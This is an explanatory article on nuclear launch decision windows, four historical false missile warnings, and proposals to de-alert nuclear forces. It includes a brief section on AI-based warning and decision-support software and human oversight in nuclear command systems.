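# Deliberate Delay in AI-Assisted Escalation Decisions

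## How much time leaders have, and ways to give them more

A deliberate delay is a wait intentionally built into equipment, a procedure or software that must pass before a person or machine can act. Governments and scholars have argued longest about such delays for nuclear weapons, because a leader warned of a missile attack may have only minutes to choose a response, and a false warning could start a nuclear war. Similar questions now arise in missile warning and cyber defence, where software helps to detect an attack and propose a response.

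The United States is the best documented case. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody's agreement. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems carry warnings to the president and orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

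### From launch to response

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the fullest public account of the sequence. It draws on interviews with a former head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces.

If Russia fires a salvo of land-based missiles, infrared sensors on US satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the air and missile warning command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Warning crews then give their commanders a first judgement of how confident they are that an attack is coming. If that confidence is high, and especially if the country is already in a crisis, the president could hear of the possible attack a few minutes after the launch.

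Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts provide the second check. They have a range of about 3,000 miles and can detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site. The military uses the term "dual phenomenology" for this pairing of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, heat and radar reflection.

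Meanwhile, officers assemble an emergency conference. They normally add more senior people as the evidence gets stronger, but if a mass surprise attack appeared to be under way, they would probably bring in the president immediately. Military leaders describe the attack, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. Some advisers may be out of reach, and the president is free to ignore the others. Once the discussion turns to an actual strike, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre opens a formal decision conference.

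The president can pick a prepared plan from a book that a military aide carries, ask for a new plan, or wait. New plans take time, partly because lawyers review them even in a crisis. To give an order, the president proves his or her identity with a code on a card. The Pentagon centre can turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and send it within a minute. Crews can launch silo-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as little as two minutes after receiving the message. Submarines need about 15 minutes by Knight-Boyle's account, or 12 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

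The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which a leader can still order a response. It can't be longer than the missile's flight time. The Congressional Research Service, in its briefing on launch authority, estimates a flight time of around 30 minutes from Russian territory and around 15 from a submarine close to the US coast. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives a wider range of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory.

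Estimates of the president's share of this time vary widely. NTI subtracts only the launch procedure from a 30-minute missile flight, which leaves 18 to 28 minutes for everything else, including detection and assessment. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says two or three minutes at best. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

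These are outside estimates, and they differ mainly in how much time the analyst allots to the steps around the decision. According to a 1975 RAND report, excerpted by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch. If an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the radars take ten to report, roughly 13 minutes remain to assess the data, reach and brief the president, and decide. If the missile arrives in 15 minutes, only about eight remain for the whole process, including detection.

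### Launch on warning

The hurry comes from launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. US officials usually say "launch under attack", which Lewis defines in nearly the same words.

The idea of launching on warning developed alongside the sensors. Documents from the National Security Archive show that White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner reasoned in 1959 that equipment able to detect a Soviet launch would give enough notice to fire American missiles "before they are destroyed". The first large warning radars then gave commanders 15 minutes. By 1968, a Strategic Air Command history recommended "fire on warning" as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at US silos. Planners wrote launch-on-warning options into the war plans during the Carter and Reagan administrations.

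Missiles in silos put pressure on a president to launch quickly. They cannot move and an enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits for proof may lose them. Survivable forces, which can still retaliate after a first strike, relieve that pressure. Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the "Re-Alerting Race"*, points out that most of the US nuclear force is on submarines hidden at sea, which are not under comparable pressure to launch quickly. Bombers can also leave their bases early in a crisis. On this view, a president who waits may lose the silo missiles but can still retaliate.

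That holds only if someone can still give the order. The Congressional Research Service treats damage to the command system as a stronger reason to act quickly than damage to the weapons. The United States therefore keeps airborne command posts and aircraft that can relay orders to submarines and can launch the silo missiles if the ground crews are dead or cut off. How long a president can wait depends on these command links as much as on the number of submarines.

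How much time leaders have also depends on how the other side sees its own position. Critics at the Arms Control Association, in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), object to the long-standing US requirement for "damage limitation", which calls for enough weapons to destroy most of an adversary's nuclear forces before they can be launched. They argue that it gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. If they are right, the security of American submarines does not make leaders in Moscow or Beijing less worried about losing their own forces.

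### An option, officially

The Department of Defense set out the formal US position in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", because it has arranged its forces to withstand a first strike. The department also rejected the phrase "hair trigger" for its ICBMs and preferred "day-to-day alert". It judged that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

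Under a policy of launching on warning, a president would be expected to fire in response to a credible alarm. A US president may instead "ride out" the attack. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher notes that riding it out gives leaders time to find out what has happened and leaves them forces to strike back with, though any nuclear explosion on US soil would be a catastrophe.

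Critics accept that nothing obliges a president to fire, but they argue that having the option to launch under attack pressures the president to use it. To preserve that option, the military must keep ICBMs ready to launch within minutes and present the president with a countdown. In a passage quoted by Knight-Boyle, William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina describe US policy as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses available strengthens deterrence.

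The written policy can't settle this disagreement, which is about what a president would do with a few minutes left, because it covers only what a president may do. Officials also base their confidence on the "most plausible" cases, although the procedure exists for the worst one.

The 2022 document remains the last formal posture review. In 2026 the Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review", and in August officials previewed plans for more tactical weapons. They said that declaratory policy, the public account of when the country would consider using nuclear weapons, would not change, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

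### Where a delay can go

A delay can be built into the weapon itself. De-alerting measures greatly lengthen the time it takes to launch a nuclear weapon, usually by making crews do physical work first. This delay applies even to the president. Opponents fear a re-alerting race, in which each side in a crisis hurries to make its forces ready before the other does.

Procedure can also add time, with rules that require a wait while the weapon stays ready. Dumbacher describes a proposal known as "decide under attack", in which the president learns of an assault and chooses to retaliate, but tells the military to carry out the order at a set later hour. She thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt it because it raises problems for deterrence and for the assurance of allies. A less formal check already exists when a president calls for a strike without any warning of attack. Robert Kehler,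 a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle in an interview that he would have stopped to ask why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. This check works because no missile is on its way, and it relies on officers being willing to ask.

Delay can also come before an alert reaches the decision maker. A warning centre can hold the alert until a second sensor confirms it, or can display the reasons for doubt beside it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Knight-Boyle's account, however, the president might be told within minutes on the basis of satellite data, and might order a launch before any radar data was available. If so, the two-sensor rule is a habit that could be overridden in a crisis. When an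 attack is real, every minute that a warning centre spends checking also leaves the president less time to decide.

A confirmation step is a check that a person or a second source must complete before the next action. It often comes with a delay, but it adds information as well as time. The radars supply such a check, but leaders must wait for the missiles to come into view. If ten minutes passed without new evidence, a president would still be judging the same blip, though perhaps more calmly.

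Confirmation also has limits. Satellites and radars can together confirm that missiles are in the air without showing whether the warheads are nuclear or conventional. If the weapon is a hypersonic glider, which can change course after it separates from its rocket, they may not show the target either. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the warning system reduces the leader's role to endorsing "the claim of the sensors". Sankaran suggests an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that builds the case that an alert is false. Unlike a plain delay, this would give the leader an argument to weigh.

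### What waiting costs

Waiting lowers the chance of acting on a false warning. It also raises the cost if the warning is true. A little algebra makes the trade-off easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the harm done by firing on a false warning, and *L* the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Waiting is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *F* > *p* × *L*.

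Suppose *F* is a hundred times *L*. Then waiting is right until the odds of a real attack pass a hundred to one, a probability of about 99 per cent. Nobody knows the true ratio, and these figures only illustrate what each measure changes. Survivable forces and robust command links make *L* smaller. A good confirmation step moves *p* towards zero or one. A delay alone changes neither *L* nor *p*, and makes the leader wait whatever their values are.

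The formula assumes that a warning has already arrived, so it leaves out how a policy of waiting affects the chance of an attack. The best argument for prompt launch is that an adversary who knows the United States will wait may think a first strike more worthwhile. A rule that seems wise during an alarm could therefore make real attacks more likely. The argument's strength depends on what the adversary could hope to gain. The gain might be large if the United States had only silos, but it is hard to see any gain if the country also has hidden submarines with working communications. An attacker who thought it could cut those communications would see more to gain.

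### Where AI enters

Software can sort data, recommend a response, or act. In NC3, AI is likely to do the first two. Saltini and colleagues expect it mainly in strategic warning, where it would combine the output of many sensors, and in decision support, followed by targeting. Decision-support software sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. NC3 already uses conventional software of this kind to assess threats, present options and, once a human has decided, compose the launch message.

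Faster sorting could give the president more minutes to decide, but it could also deliver a wrong answer sooner and in a more polished form. Dumbacher names inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system as the key AI risk. She adds that good training data for an early-warning model would be hard to produce, and this applies equally to Sankaran's sceptical algorithm. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make such errors harder to catch.

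The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which means the system cannot act until a person authorises it. In the 2022 review, the Pentagon promised one for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a person may approve a launch based on a picture of the situation that software has assembled. That approval meets the requirement for consent, but the person can confirm the picture only if they have other evidence to check it against and time to look at it.

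## Four false missile warnings and how they were caught

Four times between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet or Russian officers had to decide whether a reported missile attack was real, and each time the report was false. The American cases are well documented in memos to the president, a Senate inquiry and auditors' reports. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rest mostly on what people said afterwards, sometimes years later.

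### The conferences between a sensor and the president

In 1979 and 1980 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the missile warning data. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a formal conference to assess them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three grades of conference and records how often officers convened each.

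| Conference | Who took part | Times convened, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine calls, plus 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0, and none in earlier years |

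Missile display conferences happened several times a day because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat like a rocket engine's. NORAD's commander ended each conference by judging whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be, officers convened a threat assessment conference and began taking steps to protect the forces.

According to a February 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference immediately became a missile attack conference if NORAD had medium or high confidence that an attack was occurring. The national security adviser then joined the call, and the president joined if the senior participant asked.

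*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, places the event below that level, so the senators' figure of four is probably right.

Two of the four conferences were prompted by real objects, not computer faults. In October 1979 part of an old rocket falling out of orbit appeared on radar as a missile from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, took the call at four in the morning. He said afterwards that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training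 exercise. Odom told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massed Soviet missile attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false.

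Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the first anomalies in less than a minute because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected none. The threat assessment conference ruled the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

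By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether the alert also reached the nuclear forces. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He wrote the memo within two weeks of the event, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

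The best-known story about that night may describe a different false alarm. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski believed President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and decided to wait for confirmation before calling him. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November. The figure of 2,200 seems to fit June better, because a faulty chip was then writing twos into the missile counts.

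Press reports also blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape. According to the Archive, NORAD was testing software on its main warning computers when the simulated attack crossed into the live display, in a way engineers could not reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but been denied funding. Afterwards the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO.

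### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed nothing. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, SAC took less than two minutes to order its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and the Pentagon's display also began to show 200 missiles twelve minutes after the first false reading. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly already landed.

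The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending out.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers had three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Even so, the conference did not end until about half an hour after the first false display. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

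On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning appeared again. Programmers had installed a software trap after the first incident, but it did not stop the bad data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators settled on the chip as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

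In addition to the chip repair, NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added software to compare outgoing messages with the original data, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications* sets out a new procedure, under which SAC would wait for confirmation from either NORAD's confidence rating or data directly from the sensors.

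Brown had defended the old rule in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), reminding the president that bombers can escape only if their crews move early, and that an alert on the ground was much milder than the continuous airborne patrols of the 1950s and 1960s. The new step made false alerts less likely, but it also made crews slower to start when the warning was true.

Officials disagreed about how serious the danger had been. The two senators wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war. Bowsher (1985), testifying as head of the GAO in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, said the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is far from ordering it to attack. But each precaution can alarm the other side. Journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert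 might start one of their own, and a US defence official would not rule it out.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov's night

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre outside Moscow when the system reported five American ICBMs at its highest level of confidence. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) gives the popular version, in which Petrov was supposed to report an attack up the chain of command immediately but instead telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

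In later interviews Petrov said he doubted the alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles and because he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. He also said he had been far from sure. He had to judge before ground radars could have detected missiles launched from the United States. The radars later showed nothing. Engineers afterwards arranged to check the satellites' readings against those of a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm.

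Accounts differ on what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Nazir and Imtiaz write that retaliation "would have been almost certain". In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision needed confirmation from several systems. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov in the 1990s, wrote that the alarm had already gone automatically to the general staff. If so, Petrov was giving his judgement to people who already had the warning, and he was not the only barrier to retaliation.

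His judgement may still have mattered a great deal, because a report of five missiles endorsed by the duty officer would have reached people inclined to believe it. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear attack, and that senior figures feared a Western first strike in 1983.

### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

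On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast, multi-stage rocket climbing from a region where American submarines might operate. A single missile from there could have been meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

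The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase linking him to the nuclear command system. A missile fired from the Norwegian Sea could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Within that time, continued tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen as planned. Russia then tightened its handling of launch notices. In 2000 Moscow and Washington agreed to set up a joint centre for sharing warning data, but the centre never opened.

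Advocates of de-alerting often cite 1995 as the only known time a false warning activated a leader's nuclear briefcase. The main public evidence is Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Sceptics point out that he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to appear in command. Some specialists on Russian forces accept that the alarm happened but doubt that Russia came close to launching, since one rocket would have been weak evidence of an attack and relations with the West were fairly good.

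### What a second sensor is worth

In the American cases, officers checked alarms against sensors that would have reacted to a real attack. A calculation with illustrative figures shows why this check is so powerful. Suppose that in any period the chance of an attack is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one period out of 1,000.

In a billion such periods there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If a second sensor performed equally well and its errors were independent of the first's, both sensors would sound in about 980 of the attacks and in about 1,000 periods without an attack. When both sound, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 50 per cent.

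An attack is more likely during a crisis, even before any sensor detects one. If the prior chance of an attack is one in 1,000, the same sensor warning is much more likely to be real than it would be in calmer times.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack in calm | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, second sensor not yet able to report | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
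| One alarm, second sensor working but silent | 0.001% | 1% |

In calm times a single alarm is almost certainly false, so waiting for the second sensor carries little risk. Even two alarms mean only about a 50 per cent chance of a real attack, which is a reason to look for more evidence. In a crisis, a single alarm already means a 50 per cent chance, so waiting is most dangerous then. The second sensor is also most useful then, because it can move that chance to either 99.9 or 1 per cent. Once two independent alarms have sounded in a crisis, waiting longer adds little information.

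In the earlier example, firing made sense only above a threshold of about 99 per cent. Of the six cases in the table, only the one with two alarms in a crisis exceeds it.

These estimates depend on the prior probability of an attack, which nobody can measure. If a frightened leader raises it from one in a million to one in 1,000, the same two alarms will make an attack seem nearly certain rather than as likely as not. The sensors must also be independent. In June 1980 displays at SAC and the Pentagon both showed missiles, but the data came from the same chip. A second alarm that only repeats the first one's error adds no evidence, so in calm times the chance of an attack stays at 0.1 per cent.

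### Delay, information or judgement

Extra information exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, and it was available almost at once because SAC and the Pentagon had direct lines to some of the sensors. Judgement helped in June 1980, when officers saw that the numbers did not fit a real attack, but the absence of missiles on the sensors would have been strong evidence by itself. Nobody had built in a deliberate delay. If Gates's story is right, Brzezinski added one by waiting for confirmation, which was useful because another call was coming.

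Petrov's case depended most on individual judgement. He had no second sensor when he had to decide, so he relied on what he knew about American strategy and Soviet equipment. This knowledge was still a kind of evidence. If a real attack would rarely begin with five missiles, a report of exactly five makes a real attack less likely. Another officer might have taken the highest confidence rating as sufficient proof of an attack.

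In 1995, the same radars that raised the alarm showed that the rocket was harmless once it had flown far enough, so the Russians needed a few more minutes but no new source of information. Of the four cases, this one best supports waiting, although the Russians waited because they were still tracking the rocket, not because a rule required it.

So none of these events tests a fixed wait that applies regardless of the data. Time helped when more information was coming, such as a radar track or a telephone call from another post.

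### Learning only from alarms that ended well

All four warnings were false, as were the less famous ones, so a crew that dismissed every alarm without looking would have had the same perfect record. Hart and Goldwater worried about how well officers would recognise a real attack, which cannot be judged from this record. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had identified the June error, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one.

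There are also very few serious cases. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had carried a 50 per cent chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely one time in 16. Nobody has shown that the risk was anywhere near that high, but four safe outcomes can't rule it out. The record is also biased towards safe outcomes, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be no Senate report on it.

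Officials and critics drew opposite lessons from the safe outcomes. Brown concluded after November 1979 that the warning system was fundamentally sound, because people had caught the error before it could spread. A contributor to Warrior Maven, a defence website, similarly argues that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, since no missile attack conference had ever met. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks the outcomes depended partly on circumstances. If real Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false data, or if the two countries had been in a serious confrontation, officers might have launched the bombers or done worse.

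The senators' own figures make Sagan's scenario plausible. The Soviet training launch that triggered a threat assessment conference came in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened in the same hour, the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens at SAC showed many false ones, and officers would have lost their best reason for doubting the screens.

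## De-alerting: proposals to make missiles slower to launch

De-alerting would remove the time pressure of the four false alarms by making the missiles themselves slower to launch. If every missile took at least a day to launch, a president would have no reason to decide within ten minutes whether a warning was real.

In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) proposed the plan that later studies have argued over. They wrote two years after the Norwegian rocket incident, when many Russian warning radars no longer worked and power companies were cutting off electricity to nuclear bases over unpaid bills. They wanted the United States to act first, without waiting for a treaty. It would put the warheads of its 50 ten-warhead MX missiles into storage, disable about 500 Minuteman missiles, halve the number of submarines on deployment and keep those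 at sea about a day from being able to launch. Up to 576 warheads would stay hidden on six submarines. They expected Russia to follow and thought most of the work would take a year or two.

*De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), a study for Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined whether the other side could see each de-alerting measure, what it would cost, whether enough weapons would survive an attack, whether both sides would need the same time to reverse it, and whether it would hinder arms treaties. It found no measure that convincingly passed these tests. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, came to the opposite conclusion. In 2015 a commission of Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, proposed that the United States and Russia take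 20 per cent of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year and all of them within ten. Its chairman was James Cartwright, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command.

These studies disagree less about engineering than about how much deterrence requires. Karas admits that the importance of his criteria depends on that question. If a few hundred hidden warheads are enough to deter anyone, it hardly matters that a disabled missile is an easier target, or that the other side might secretly ready some of its own missiles. If deterrence requires the ability to destroy an enemy's forces promptly, each of his criteria can become a reason to reject de-alerting.

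### What each measure would add

Most of the times below are estimates from Karas or from Blair's later and more detailed proposals in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*. The range for safety switches comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* (2015).

| Measure | Time added | How crews reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Seconds to minutes | Reload the wartime coordinates |
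| Take target data and prompt-launch plans offline | Many hours for the data, many days for the procedures | Re-target the missiles and restore the old plans |
| Open the safety switches in silos | Half a day to several days for 450 missiles | Visit every silo and reset the switch |
| Block the silo lids | At least hours per silo | Bring in a crane or bulldozer |
| Disable guidance or power units | Hours, or days at most | Reconnect or replace the part |
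| Remove the warheads | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for a large force | Fetch the warheads and refit them |
| Lower the readiness of submarines at sea | About a day | Prepare the launch tubes and electronics |
| Keep submarines out of range | A day or more | Sail towards the targets |

### Switches, lids and guidance units

Each silo already has a safety switch, which maintenance crews turn so that no launch command can reach the missile while they are working on it. If crews turned the switch in every silo and left, the missiles would not launch even if officers in the launch control centres carried out a launch order.

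The time needed to undo this depends mainly on the number of repair teams. If each team needs two hours per silo, including the drive, 75 teams could restore 450 missiles in 12 hours, while 15 teams would need 60. In both cases the first missiles would be ready after two hours, so the switches would delay a mass launch much longer than a small one. That suits their purpose fairly well, since advocates most fear a mass launch ordered in a hurry before the missiles can be destroyed.

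Opening a missile's switch leaves it as well protected from a nearby explosion as before, and removes only the option of launching it before the explosion. Karas thought this would be a modest sacrifice for the United States, which had already said it did not rely on launching on warning and so had accepted that it might lose its silos. Russia had more to give up because it depended much more on its land-based missiles.

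A cruder method is to block the silo lids. Blair and colleagues describe a Russian lid that is opened by a gas generator. If technicians removed the generator, only a large crane could lift the lid. Another suggestion was to pile rocks on top. Karas pointed out that the pile would have to be too heavy for the lid to push aside, and that a satellite could not tell real rocks from fake ones. Crews would also have to clear the lid each time the missile needed maintenance, a serious burden for Russia's ageing liquid-fuelled missiles. An enemy could prolong the delay by bombing the cranes and bulldozers, perhaps with conventional weapons.

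Disabling a missile's guidance or power unit does not require heavy machinery. In the 1990s, Russian experts considered removing the battery that runs a missile's guidance system in flight. They also considered replacing the pointed nose cone with a flat cover that would shelter the warheads but prevent the missile from flying. Such changes are hard to verify, because a foreign inspector who sees that a part is missing cannot know whether the missile has a spare or can work without it unless the owner hands over detailed designs.

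### Taking the warheads off

Removing warheads gives the longest delay. It is also the easiest measure to confirm, because satellites can detect the work and the START treaties already allowed inspectors to look under a missile's nose cone. The United States preferred this method for missiles that Russia had agreed to scrap.

One obstacle to removing warheads from missiles is where to store them. A Russian analyst whom Karas quotes calculated that each missile division would need a store for 180 to 200 warheads, with its own security and climate control, at a cost of several million dollars that Russia did not have. Putting the warheads back could also take longer than planners wanted. According to Blair, the US Air Force had so few trained crews, vehicles and loading bays that it would have needed years to re-arm its whole land-based missile force.

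Warheads stored in a few depots would also be easier to destroy than warheads spread across hundreds of silos. Blair therefore proposed keeping the warheads widely spread and close to their missiles. Half of the 450 Minuteman silos would hold unarmed missiles, and neighbouring silos would hold their warheads. On each of 11 submarines, 11 tubes would hold missiles and another 11 would hold the warheads. Crews could rearm the missiles in days to weeks, and an attacker would still have to destroy hundreds of silos and a fleet at sea. If Russia took matching steps, each side would have a reserve of about 500 warheads.

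Blair was more cautious about moving everything into central depots, which would lengthen the launch delay to weeks or months. He wanted every nuclear state to take part first, with an exact count of warheads, agreed rules for re-arming, limits on conventional forces and depots strong enough to withstand a small nuclear attack.

### Submarines

Missile submarines at sea can be made slower to fire without becoming easier to find. In 1997, about half of the American missile submarines at sea were on "modified alert" while traveling to their patrol areas. Their crews would have needed around 18 hours to prepare for launch, which included removing flood plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues proposed keeping the submarines in that state. Blair later suggested adding about 24 hours by sending them out without "inverters", electronic devices that crews fit to the launch tubes. Global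 Zero asked for a delay of 24 to 72 hours in its reply to the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review.

Crews could go further by removing the missiles' guidance sets and storing them on board. Russian crews could not do this because they could not reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

None of this is visible from outside, so it would do little to reassure Moscow. Keeping submarines beyond the range of their targets is easier to demonstrate. Karas sketched a procedure in which Russia would name one American submarine, which would have to surface within a few hours. Observers would fly out, confirm its position and report it only after an agreed wait, giving the submarine time to disappear again. The other submarines would stay hidden throughout.

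The same measures would have hurt Russia much more. In the late 1990s it typically had two submarines at sea and kept others at the pier, ready to fire. Most of its truck-mounted missiles sat in garages with sliding roofs. Missiles on a submarine in port or a truck in a garage survive a surprise attack only if they are launched in time, so a delay removes their main protection. Karas concluded that any lock on the trucks should prevent them from firing but let them drive away, and that crews should be able to undo it in the field. No American weapon was in the same position, so an even trade was difficult to design.

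### Checking the other side

Blair and colleagues proposed using the inspections START allowed, and later adding electronic seals that would report by satellite if anyone replaced a missing part. Karas suggested putting sensors on the silo doors to give prompt notice of work at many silos at once.

Random inspections detect large-scale cheating more reliably than small-scale cheating. If a country disables 450 missiles and then secretly restores 45, inspectors who visit 22 silos at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one restored missile. If it restores only ten, they must visit more than 90 silos to have the same chance. New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year.

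Verification also depends on how long it takes to return missiles to alert. If crews can restore the whole force in half a day, an inspection last month proves almost nothing about today. Warhead removal is easier to verify because re-arming many missiles takes weeks, giving inspectors or satellites several chances to detect it. The measures that are cheapest and quickest to adopt are therefore also the hardest to verify.

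Blair also noted that deeper de-alerting is easier to verify but makes verification errors more dangerous. Ten hidden warheads change little when both sides have thousands ready to launch, but if both have locked their warheads in a few depots, ten hidden ones could destroy most of the other side's arsenal.

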